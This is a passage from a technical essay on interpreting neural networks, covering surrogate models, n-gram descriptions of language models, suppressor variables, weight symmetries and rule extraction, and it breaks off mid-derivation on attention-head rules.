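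So on positions like these, the network's value rises and falls with material roughly as a chess teacher would expect. An earlier study, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), fitted piece counts to the results of AlphaZero's games and got 3.05 for the knight, 3.33 for the bishop, 5.63 for the rook and 9.5 for the queen. Tang and colleagues describe those figures as coming from AlphaZero's predicted outcomes, but they came from the actual outcomes, so they don't measure the network's evaluations.

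The earlier figures also show why the later match reveals little about how the network computes its value. Training pushes that value towards the results of games. If piece counts predict results with weights near 3, 3, 5 and 9, fitting them to the output of any network that predicts results well will probably give similar weights, whether the network adds up pieces or does something different. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their approach measures correlation, not causation.

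The network almost certainly does more than count pieces. The formula gives the same value to every position with equal material, including most openings, and the fit excluded those positions. McGrath and colleagues could also use the network's internal signals to predict whether one side was threatening checkmate on the next move, which is information a piece count doesn't include.

Tang and colleagues show how inaccurate a fixed piece value can be, although they used a different engine, Stockfish. They define a piece's value as the change in Stockfish's evaluation when they remove the piece from the board, and trained networks to predict it. Their best network valued one black bishop at about 4.5 pawns and another, on the same square in a different position, at 9.5. A simpler network gave both bishops the same value, about 5.4, because it received only the piece's type, colour and square.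 On games between grandmasters, the simpler network's average error was 0.78 pawns, compared with 0.65 for the network that also received the rest of the board.

McGrath and colleagues went beyond piece counts by fitting the same kind of formula using six terms from Stockfish 8, an older version with a hand-written evaluation. The terms were material, imbalance (which combinations of pieces each side has), king safety, mobility, space and threats. They divided each term by its standard deviation to put the weights on the same scale.

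In the journal version, no weight differed reliably from zero before training, so the match passes a control comparison with an untrained network. The weights on material and space were the first to differ from zero, at 2,000 steps. Those on king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps but grew substantially only from 32,000. The weight on imbalance ended near zero.

These terms can distinguish positions with the same pieces, so they add evidence that the network's value comes to reflect more than material. Their order of appearance is less certain. The 2021 version says material emerges at 16,000 steps and space emerges late with a low weight. The two accounts may use different thresholds, since a weight can be reliably above zero long before it is large. The terms also overlap (a side with more pieces usually has more moves), so the size of a weight is a poor guide to how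 much the network relies on that term.

### Rules for predicting the next word

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used a larger set of reference rules to describe a language model's predictions. The main model had 160 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and learned from simple children's stories that another model had generated. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and Nguyen's rules predict the next token by counting n-grams in the training stories. They use at most the last seven tokens, and each rule keeps, drops or averages over each of them. With the context "the tired dog", three of the rules would be:

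| Treatment of "tired" | What the rule counts in the training stories |
| --- | --- |
| Keep it | Tokens that follow "the tired dog" |
| Drop it | Tokens that follow "the dog" |
| Average over it | Tokens that follow "the", then any one token, then "dog" |

If "the dog" occurs 1,000 times and "slept" comes next 20 times, the second rule gives "slept" a probability of 2%. Averaging is useful for words whose exact identity matters little, since similar words may follow "tired dog" and "brown dog". After removing duplicates, Nguyen had 378 rules.

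Nguyen then used 100 stories that the model had not seen, about 22,000 tokens, and for each token selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. Distance was half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. In one story, the model's top prediction after "Roxy loved to" was "play", though the story continued with "climb". The closest rule averaged over the name and also predicted "play".

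The selected rule had the same top prediction as the model 78% of the time, or 79% with a different measure of distance. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 65% and 68%. These numbers are surprisingly high, but Nguyen selected each rule after seeing the model's output. Nguyen's results for smaller sets of rules show how much this matters:

| Rule used for each token | Children's stories | Wikipedia |
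| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest recent context that occurs in the training data | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Closest rule that keeps only the most recent tokens | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Closest rule that keeps or drops tokens | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Closest of all 378 rules | 78.0% | 65.0% |

The first two rows use the same few rules, which keep the last token, the last two, and so on up to seven. In the first row, the training data alone determine which rule applies, so the choice is a real prediction about the model. In the second, Nguyen chose the rule using the model's output, and agreement rose by about nine points on both datasets, which shows that hindsight inflates the figure. A better way of choosing in advance, such as ignoring long contexts that occur only once or twice, might recover part of the gain, but someone would have to specify and test it.

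The remaining 12 points come from adding more rules, which may describe the model better or may just offer more chances of a lucky match. Nguyen discusses an extreme case, a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own token, so that some rule would match the model's top prediction every time. To show that the 378 rules are not like this, Nguyen reports that the average distance from the model's probabilities fell from 0.47 for the rule chosen in advance to 0.27 for the closest of all 378. This excludes the extreme case, because a rule that puts all its probability on one token is at least 0.5 away whenever the model divides its probability evenly between two tokens. But adding rules can never increase the distance to the closest one, so some of the fall would have happened anyway.

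One remedy would be to choose the rule using one trained model and score it on another. Nguyen trained five copies of the model on the same stories in different orders, though for another purpose. Where the five copies agreed, a simple rule was usually close to their predictions, even for contexts rare in the training data. This is better evidence of rule-like behaviour than the 78% figure, because the rule had to fit all five copies. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, because the method doesn't predict which rule will fit a new context.

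In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) avoided the hindsight problem by using one formula for all contexts. They predicted the log probability a model gives a word from how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. They fitted the weights of these three quantities separately for each of about 1,400 saved models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and the results were almost identical on held-out words.

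At its best the formula explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. However, this peak came early in training, when the models' predictions depended mostly on how common each word was. The fit then dropped, though it stayed above 50% even for the largest models. The 98% therefore describes a barely trained model. (These percentages aren't comparable with Nguyen's, which count matching top predictions.)

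### What a faithful surrogate can miss

A surrogate can have high fidelity without containing the reason a network predicts well, which is often what people read it to find out. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this with a linearity score, which is the $R^2$ between a network's outputs and the linear formula that best reproduces them. A score of 1 means the network behaves exactly like a linear formula on the inputs tested. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve $y = x \sin(x)$ with added noise. The network fitted the curve well, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01 because a straight line couldn't reproduce its outputs.

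The more interesting case is a network that predicts people's medical insurance costs:

| Comparison | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Linear surrogate with the network's outputs (linearity score) | 0.92 |
| Network with actual costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted directly to actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate with actual costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduces most of the variation in the network's outputs, yet it predicts costs worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data by least squares. It could not have done better on those data, because least squares finds the linear formula with the smallest squared error. Whatever makes the network better than every linear model has to be in the 8% of the variation in its outputs that the surrogate leaves out.

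The gap between 0.78 and 0.67 is oddly large, though. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same data, they differ only by the linear trend in the network's errors. To produce this gap, the trend would have to account for 0.11 of the 0.13 of the variance that the network leaves unexplained. A linear correction would then raise the network's $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98. Training is unlikely to leave such an easy improvement, so the gap probably comes partly from differences in how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models. The conclusion that fidelity and accuracy are separate doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

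TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees fitted directly to the data, but they are not a counterexample. Tree-fitting programs usually choose one question at a time and don't find the best possible tree, so learning from a network's outputs can help them find a better one. A surrogate can therefore predict better or worse than a directly fitted model of the same kind, depending on the kind of model, and the only way to find out is to fit both.

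Eshbaugh also trained networks on California house prices, leaving out the areas with the highest and lowest incomes. The linearity score was about 0.65 within the training range but 0.29 for the lowest-income tenth, so a fidelity score may not hold for new inputs.

### Agreement about which inputs matter

Two models can also give similar outputs while depending on different inputs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured this for language models. Its surrogates are open models, whose weights anyone can inspect, used in place of closed models that outsiders can only query. Although these surrogates are not simple models fitted to a network, the problem is the same, because researchers want to study one model to draw conclusions about another.

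Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 yes/no questions, each with a passage of text. For each question they recorded the log-odds, which is the log probability of one answer minus that of the other. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. For each pair of models they computed $r^2$, the squared correlation, and found a median of 0.718 for the log-odds but 0.451 for the changes. When they deleted single words instead, the agreement on changes was 0.168.

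The comparison has a catch, which the team found by splitting the questions by their correct answer:

| Questions | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on effects of deleting sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

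Good models give high log-odds when the answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false". Pooling all questions therefore produces a high correlation between the models even if their confidence varies differently within each group, much as the rule that always outputs "no" gets high fidelity from the easy cases. Within each group, most of the difference between the two kinds of agreement disappears. The difference reverses for questions that both models got right, though restricting the range of log-odds also tends to lower the correlation between the models.

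This study is weak evidence that models agree more on answers than on what the answers depend on. It is better evidence that two models can share most of their answers and still differ a lot in which sentences affect them. The 0.451 is well above the 0.175 that Chlenski and colleagues got by shuffling the changes, but far below the 0.913 or more that they got by repeating the same measurements.

The same test works for a simple surrogate. In the pneumonia case, one could switch the asthma entry in the input to both the network and the surrogate, then compare how much their predicted risks change. Similar attention patterns can't replace this test. Among the open models, the median agreement on average attention was 0.904, but a model's attention explained almost none of the effects of deleting sentences (a median of 0.002).

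How well one model can substitute for another also varies from question to question. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to guess which sentence in a passage had the most influence on GPT-4o, a closed one. In the third of cases where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. In that third, comparing the words of each sentence with the question was right 63% of the time, and guessing at random 29%. Qwen's guesses were no more accurate on the questions where it was most confident in its answer.

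## Why a large weight need not mean an important input

Deleting sentences one at a time is a slow way to find out what a model depends on. With a linear formula, such as the one fitted to AlphaZero's value, you can identify important inputs by their large weights without running an experiment, if the inputs are unrelated to each other and on the same scale. If the inputs are correlated, an input that doesn't help predict the answer on its own can have the largest weight.

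### An input that only cancels noise

Suppose a model has to work out a number $z$ from two measurements:

$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The first contains the answer plus some noise $n$, and the second contains only the noise. Both $z$ and $n$ average zero and are independent of each other. Weights of 1 and −1 recover the answer exactly:

$$x_1 - x_2 = (z + n) - n = z$$

For example, if $z$ is 1 and $n$ is 3, the measurements are 4 and 3, and their difference is 1. The two weights are equally large, but someone who saw only $x_2$ could do no better than guess the average of $z$. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it helps suppress noise in another input.

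Let $z$ have a variance of 1 and $n$ a variance of 4, so that $x_1$ has a variance of 5. The best linear rule that uses $x_1$ alone multiplies it by 1/5, and the share of the variance in $z$ that it explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_1, z)^2}{\text{Var}(x_1)\,\text{Var}(z)} = \frac{1^2}{5 \times 1} = 0.2$$

So $x_1$ explains 20% by itself, $x_2$ explains nothing by itself, and together they explain everything.

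This example comes from brain research, where $n$ might be a heartbeat that two sensors both pick up. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) also construct a worse case in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The first input has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct class, and the second has a correlation of 0.04, which is only sampling error because they built it to contain no information about the class. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the second input twice the weight of the first. Keeping only the inputs with the largest weights would therefore not solve the problem.

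Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, however, so a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. Age then gets a weight even though the disease is equally common at all ages. (The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records was different, since asthmatics in those records really did die less often.)

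### Weights and activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to compute an activation pattern, which is the covariance of each input with the model's output. For a linear model with weights $w$ and output $\hat{z}$, the pattern is

$$a \propto \text{Cov}(x, \hat{z}) = \Sigma_x w$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the table of the inputs' variances and covariances. The full formula also divides by the variance of the output, which is 1 here. In the example, the variances are 5 and 4 and the covariance is 4:

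$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 - 4 \\ 4 - 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights (1, −1) describe how the function computes its output, and the pattern (1, 0) describes which inputs carry the signal. Haufe and colleagues note that a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, because it shows where the signal is, while a brain–computer interface needs only the weights, because it only has to extract the signal accurately. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the weights and the pattern differ only in scale, because each entry of the pattern is the weight times that input's variance.

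The pattern can mislead too. The weaker model $\hat{z} = 0.2\,x_1$ uses only the first input, but the covariances with its output are 1 for $x_1$ and 0.8 for $x_2$. The pattern therefore makes $x_2$ look important even though the model doesn't use it. This happens because the model's output still contains noise that is correlated with $x_2$.

Haufe and colleagues note that, for a model fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern equals the covariance of each input with the correct answers. One could then compute the pattern without looking at the model, so a rule that matches the pattern may match only the data.

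### What it means to use an input

*Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that the same weights in a linear model can do different jobs. Weights of 1 and −1 cancel noise in the example above. In a loan model with income and debt as inputs, the same weights would combine two separate pieces of evidence if income and debt were unrelated. Someone looking only at the weights can't tell which is happening, so reading them correctly requires knowledge of the data. The paper therefore disputes the view, which people often hold, that linear models are self-explanatory. That view is why the pneumonia team preferred logistic regression.

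A hiring model with a weight on sex, for example, may be using sex to predict performance or removing its influence from another input, such as a test score. Deleting the weight would help in the first case and do harm in the second. In the two-input example, setting the second weight to 0 changes the output to $z + n$, which depends on $n$, unlike the original output. The mean squared error rises from 0 to 4, whereas always answering with the average would give an error of 1.

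*Feature salience* (2026) describes the same ambiguity for watermarks in images. A watermark could have a high importance score because the model uses it as a shortcut to the answer or because the model cancels it out. A model that cancels it out may do just as well on images without a watermark.

The −1 can be defended as correct. Raising $x_2$ by 1 while leaving $x_1$ alone lowers the output by 1, so the function does use $x_2$. But if the noise itself rises by 1, both measurements rise and the output stays the same. Whether the output "depends on" $x_2$ is therefore a matter of which change one means.

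Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between the two approaches depends on the application. They found that one worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), critics of the first approach object that changing one input alone can create combinations that never occur, while critics of the second say that it confuses association with cause. The two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent.

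Looking at the weights seems to be a sound way to compare a model with a reference rule, because the rule describes the function the model should compute. Weights of 1 and −1 confirm that the model follows the rule "subtract the second measurement from the first", but they don't show that the second measurement predicts the answer.

### Tests on data with known answers

Many explanation methods give each input an importance score. On a linear model, several of them roughly return the weights, including LIME, which fits a local linear surrogate. Permutation importance instead shuffles one input across the records and measures how much the error grows. In the two-input example, the mean squared error starts at 0. Shuffling $x_1$ raises it to 10 and shuffling $x_2$ raises it to 8, so the suppressor looks nearly as important as the input that contains the answer.

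*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a two-input problem of this kind. The suppressor gets a nonzero importance score from LIME, permutation importance and SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's contribution over different combinations of the other inputs. It gets a score of exactly zero from the activation pattern and a few other methods that account for correlations in the data.

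Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, using 100 sets of 1,000 tiny images in two classes. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners, while a distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right. They trained linear classifiers and scored each explanation method by its AUC for ranking class-related pixels above unrelated ones. Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, LIME and permutation importance stayed around 0.6, little better than guessing, while the activation pattern came close to 1.

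The scoring favours the pattern because it counts a pixel as important only if the pixel is statistically related to the class, which is nearly what the pattern measures. A method that correctly reported which pixels the classifier uses would lose points for every suppressor it reported. The test is good evidence against reading importance scores as facts about the data, but it is little help in judging whether they describe the model correctly.

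Suppressors may also be less of a problem in some real data. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, took recordings from 38 electrodes in an epilepsy patient's brain, added an artificial signal to some of them and trained linear classifiers to detect it. Electrodes without the signal seldom ranked in the top ten by weight, and when they did, the signal was usually weak. However, the study didn't vary how strongly noise was correlated across electrodes, and suppressors are useful because of that correlation.

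Another weakness of the activation pattern is that it examines one input at a time. If the answer is whether two inputs have the same sign, each input may be uncorrelated with the answer, and the pattern can then be zero for both. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes this general objection to examining inputs separately.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tried to extend the pattern to such problems. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

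1. Fit a linear surrogate around one example, as LIME does.
2. Take the training data and give more weight to records close to that example.
3. Measure how each input varies with the surrogate's output across those records, and report this instead of the surrogate's weights.

In a test with three inputs, $s_1 + d$, $s_2 - d$ and $d$, where the class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign, LIME gave the suppressor $d$ substantial importance and PatternLocal gave it almost none. But the proof that the suppressor's score is exactly zero uses the correlations in the whole dataset. Within a very small neighbourhood the inputs vary almost independently, and PatternLocal then returns roughly the surrogate's own weights. The neighbourhood has to be wide enough to preserve the correlations but narrow enough for a linear surrogate to fit.

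On larger images of block shapes in noise, PatternLocal did better than the other explanation methods on two nonlinear tasks. In the hardest condition, where the shapes moved and rotated and neighbouring pixels shared noise, simple edge filters did about as well or better. Edge filters are a useful control because they don't use the model at all. On example brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack sharp edges, the edge filters failed and PatternLocal matched the lesions better. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings using the known correct pixels, which somebody explaining a real model would not have.

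### Different weights, same outputs

In the examples so far, there was one best set of weights. Often there are many. Suppose that a dataset contains the same temperature in two columns and that the correct output is three times the temperature. Weights of 3 and 0 work, and so do weights of 10 and −7. If both columns contain a 2:

$$3 \times 2 + 0 \times 2 = 6$$
$$10 \times 2 - 7 \times 2 = 6$$

The second model has a large negative weight on a temperature column even though its output rises with temperature. The two models give the same output only when the two columns hold the same value. If someone enters 2 in the first column and 3 in the second, the first model outputs 6 and the second outputs −1. Inputs that are almost copies cause a milder form of the problem, because small changes in the training data can then shift the weights a lot.

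Other changes to the weights preserve the output for every possible input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey them. One is the rescaling that left the outputs of the hypothetical adding network unchanged. It also works for ReLU units, which output their sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a factor of 10 applied to a unit with an incoming weight of 2, an outgoing weight of 3, no bias and an input of 1.5:

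$$3 \times \max(0,\ 2 \times 1.5) = 9$$
$$0.3 \times \max(0,\ 20 \times 1.5) = 9$$

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, leaves the network's output unchanged. The size of a single weight next to a ReLU unit therefore means little by itself. With tanh units, only flipping the signs of the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves the output unchanged.

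Reordering the hidden units together with their weights also does not change the output. A layer of 12 units has 479,001,600 possible orders, so there is no reason to expect the fifth unit in one network to correspond to the fifth in another. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that attention heads have no fixed order either. In *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe methods for matching corresponding units in two networks, which researchers have used to merge independently trained models.

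Attention allows even more freedom. Before scaling, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^T = x_i \, W_Q W_K^T \, x_j^T$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. Only their product matters. For any invertible matrix $g$, one can replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q g^{-1}$ and $W_K$ with $W_K g^T$, and every score stays the same. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$, which passes a head's result on to the rest of the network, have the same freedom, so *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product $W_V W_O$ is identifiable from the attention output. Ordinary hidden layers are more restricted because, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) explains, they apply a function such as ReLU to each unit separately between the two sets of weights.

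Some transformers use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), queries and keys can then be rotated only within fixed pairs of coordinates if the attention scores are to stay unchanged, while values and outputs can still be rotated freely. The query–key product must also include the position rotation between its two matrices, so there is a different product for each distance between words.

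Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, turn such cases into a general test. If a change to the weights preserves the function but alters a quantity, that quantity belongs to the particular set of weights and not to the model. The angle between two keys fails this test. Without rotary embeddings, multiplying the first coordinate of every key by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every query by 10 leaves all the attention scores unchanged. But the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) become (10, 0) and (10, 1), and the angle between them falls from 45 to about 6 degrees. Yao and colleagues find that rotary embeddings allow fewer such changes but do not make these angles meaningful.

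### What to compare instead

The table lists a better comparison for each of these cases, along with one for inputs in different units.

| What can vary without changing the outputs | What to compare |
| --- | --- |
| The units of an input, such as years or months | Standardised coefficients |
| How identical inputs share the weight | The sum of their weights |
| The scale of a ReLU unit | Each incoming weight times each outgoing weight |
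| The order of hidden units or attention heads | Units or heads after matching them |
| The separate matrices in an attention head | $W_Q W_K^T$ and $W_V W_O$ |

A standardised coefficient is the weight times the input's standard deviation, divided by the answer's standard deviation. Standardising removes the effect of units but doesn't expose a suppressor. In the two-input example the standardised coefficients are 2.24 and −2, so $x_2$ still looks important. The inputs' correlations with the answer are 0.45 and 0, and reporting them next to the coefficients makes the suppressor obvious. For a least-squares model, multiplying each coefficient by its input's correlation gives shares, here 1 and 0, that add up to $R^2$.

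Units affect weights and activation patterns in opposite ways. If the numbers in a column become ten times larger, the weight must become ten times smaller, but the entry in the pattern becomes ten times larger. Yao and colleagues make the corresponding point about networks' internal signals. A probe's weights and a direction in the signals are lists of the same length, but they change differently when the coordinates change, so the angle between them can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

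A quantity can pass Yao and colleagues' test and still be the same for networks that compute different functions. For example, multiplying each ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights and adding up the results gives a total that does not depend on the units' scale or order. A network with one input and two hidden units, whose incoming weights are 1 and −1 and whose outgoing weights are both 1, computes the absolute value of its input. Its total is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a network that always outputs 0.

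It is therefore useful to compare the outputs, attention weights and responses to edited inputs as well, because none of these change when someone rescales ReLU units, reorders hidden units or replaces the query and key matrices in the ways described above. The same applies when the reference is a set of weights built by hand, for instance to make a transformer carry out gradient descent. If the trained and hand-built matrices differ but their products agree, the difference is not evidence against a match.

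## Extracting rules from the weights

A surrogate model describes how a network behaves on the inputs someone has run through it. With access to the weights, researchers can sometimes prove that a rule holds for every possible input. Craven describes methods of both kinds from the first decade of rule extraction.

Saito and Nakano's 1988 method only queried the network. To test the rule "A and not B", it switched on input A, left every other input off and checked that the network gave the answer the rule predicted. It then switched on B as well and checked that the answer changed. To save time, the method limited the number of "not" conditions in a rule. If a network follows "A and not B and not C and not D" and the limit is two, the method can accept "A and not B and not C", which fails when D is on.

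Gallant's 1993 method used the weights to test each rule. It fixed the inputs in the rule, let the others take any allowed value, and computed the range of values that each hidden unit and then the output could take. It accepted a rule only if the whole output range fell on the right side of the threshold, so it never accepted a wrong one. But it could reject correct rules because it treated hidden units as independent. Suppose one hidden unit outputs A and another outputs 1 − A. Their sum is always 1, but adding their separate ranges of 0 to 1 gives a range of 0 to 2.

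Both methods search for rules that connect the network's inputs directly to its answer. A rule can require each yes/no input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out, so 20 inputs allow $3^{20}$ rules, or about 3.5 billion. The alternative, extracting a rule for each unit and then combining the rules, usually takes less computation, but it only works if a short rule can describe what each unit does.

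### Rules for a single unit

Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, call the simplest unit-by-unit method SUBSET. It looks for sets of conditions that guarantee that a unit is on, whatever its other inputs are. Take a unit with weights of 4, 4 and −3 on inputs A, B and C, which is on when the sum is above 6. A and B can only help when they are on, and C can only help when it is off, so each input needs checking in just one direction. Inputs that the rule doesn't mention take their least favourable values:

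| Conditions | Lowest possible sum | Guaranteed on? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 − 3 = 1 | No |
| A and not C | 4 | No |
| A and B | 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 | No |
| A and B and not C | 4 + 4 = 8 | Yes |

The remaining combinations also fail, so the rule is "A and B and not C". This rule is exact when every input is 0 or 1.

The difficulty is that the number of subsets doubles with each added input, from 8 for three inputs to about a million for 20. Checking the largest weights first saves some work, because if the input with the largest weight can't switch the unit on alone, no other single input can. But Craven notes that the number of subsets to check can still grow exponentially. According to Towell and Shavlik, versions of SUBSET that take shortcuts also tend to produce repetitive rules that are hard to interpret.

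Many of these repetitive rules were variations on "at least two of these three conditions", so Towell and Shavlik wrote a program that searches for such rules directly. They called them N-of-M rules, though M-of-N is now the more common name. The program has six steps:

1. Group the links into a unit that have similar weights.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average.
3. Drop groups that don't affect whether the unit is on.
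4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds.
5. Write down each unit as a weighted count of conditions and a threshold.
6. Where possible, simplify this to "at least N of these M conditions".

In their example, a unit has seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. The weights on A, C and F average 6.1, and the other four average 1.1. Any two of A, C and F give 12.2, which exceeds the threshold, but one of them plus all four small weights gives only 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5. The small weights therefore never affect the result, and the rule is "at least 2 of A, C and F". SUBSET would need three separate rules to express this.

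Real units are rarely this simple, so in step 3 the program usually drops every group that is not needed for any training example. The rule can therefore lose a group that matters only for unusual inputs.

Alexander and Mozer (1995, 1999) avoided most of the search by using weight templates, which are patterns of weights that each correspond to one rule. For "A and B and not C", the weights are $p$, $p$ and $-p$ and the threshold is $1.5p$, for any positive $p$. If all three conditions hold, the sum is $2p$, and otherwise it is at most $p$. For "A and B", the weights are $p$, $p$ and 0, with the same threshold.

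We can measure the fit by adding up the squared differences between the unit's weights and threshold and the template's. For the unit with weights 4, 4 and −3, the "A and B" template fits best at $p = 4$, where the only error comes from its lack of the −3 weight and the total is 9. The template for "A and B and not C" fits best at about $p = 3.8$, with a total of 0.8. Craven reports that the number of templates to consider grows with the square of the number of inputs, so 20 inputs need hundreds of comparisons rather than a million.

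The closest template can still be the wrong rule. If the weight on C were −1.95, the unit would be on whenever A and B are on, because 8 − 1.95 is still above 6. But the template for "A and B and not C" would fit better, with a total of 3.4 against 3.8. It is therefore worth checking that the rule and the unit give the same outputs, especially for inputs where the sum is close to the threshold.

### Units that are nearly on or off

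All these unit-by-unit methods assume that each unit's output is always close to 1 or 0. Towell and Shavlik also assumed that each unit keeps its meaning during training, which let them label the extracted rules. Both assumptions were reasonable because they built their networks from rules. A program called KBANN turned a set of hand-written rules into a network with one unit for most terms in the rules, strong weights where the rules required a connection and weak weights elsewhere. Before training, the network gave the same answers as the rules. Towell and Shavlik inspected the networks after training and found that both assumptions held.

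One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. The hand-written rules were right on only 50% of examples. After training a network of about 3,000 links, the team reduced it to roughly a dozen M-of-N rules, which did at least as well as the network on new examples. SUBSET's rules did significantly worse than the network.

These results measure the rules' accuracy, not their fidelity to the network. In earlier tests the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than the networks, so they must have disagreed with the networks on some examples. Towell and Shavlik suggested that extraction removes some overfitting. That would help someone who wants good rules about DNA, but it would make the rules a less faithful description of what the network does.

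The extracted rules also left out a condition in the original rules about the DNA's conformation. EITHER, a program that revises rules without a network, dropped the same rules. Towell and Shavlik concluded that the deletion reflects the data rather than their method. By the same reasoning, the deletion reveals little specific to the network.

Networks that start from random weights violate the assumptions, as Towell and Shavlik acknowledge. The three-input unit shows why the size of the weights matters. Suppose its output is a logistic function of the sum minus the threshold, which gives a value between 0 and 1. If we multiply the weights and the threshold by 3, the extracted rule stays the same, but the outputs don't:

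| Inputs that are on | Weights 4, 4, −3; threshold 6 | Weights 12, 12, −9; threshold 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| A, B and C | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| A only | 0.12 | 0.002 |

The unit with large weights is almost fully on or off. The other one passes intermediate values to the next layer, where the rules can wrongly predict that a unit is on or that it is off. Suppose the three-input unit is in a later layer and receives 0.7 from A, 0.7 from B and 0 from C. The rule treats A and B as on and predicts a sum above the threshold, but the sum is only 5.6, which is below it. If A and B are 1 and C is 0.6, the rule treats C as on and predicts a sum below the threshold, but the sum is 6.2, which is above it.

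Some researchers changed the training so that the assumptions would hold. Blasig, for example, used a penalty that pushed weights towards −6, 0 or 6. Craven objects that a network with special training may learn something different from an ordinary one, so its rules don't show what the ordinary network learned. He also points out that unit-by-unit rule sets grow with the size of the network, even if a larger network has learned nothing more complicated.

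### Rules for attention heads

An attention head has no threshold, because its output is a weighted average. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) nevertheless extracted rules from the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using features from sparse autoencoders to describe each head's inputs and outputs.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's internal signal as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the signal, and its activation is a non-negative number that measures how strongly it is present. Friedman and colleagues used an existing dictionary of 24,576 features for the input and trained a dictionary of 2,048 features for each head's output. People usually interpret features by looking at texts that activate them strongly, but Friedman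 and colleagues wanted to use the weights to work out when an output feature activates.

Let $d_k$ be the direction of input feature $k$ and $u$ the direction used to detect an output feature. They define two scores:

$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^{\top} W_V^{\top} u \qquad\qquad \text{attn}(q, k) = d_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_k$$

The value score measures how much feature $k$ raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to a position with feature $k$. The attention score measures how strongly a position with feature $q$ attends to a position with feature $k$. The attention score uses the product of the query and key matrices, so changes to these matrices that leave attention unchanged also leave the score unchanged.

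Leaving out the part of the signal that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, the output feature's activation at position $t$ is then

$$\text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, \text{value}(k)\right)$$

where $f_k(x_i)$ is the activation of input feature $k$ at position $i$, and $a_{t,i}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $i$. The attention weights depend on the attention scores of all pairs of active features:

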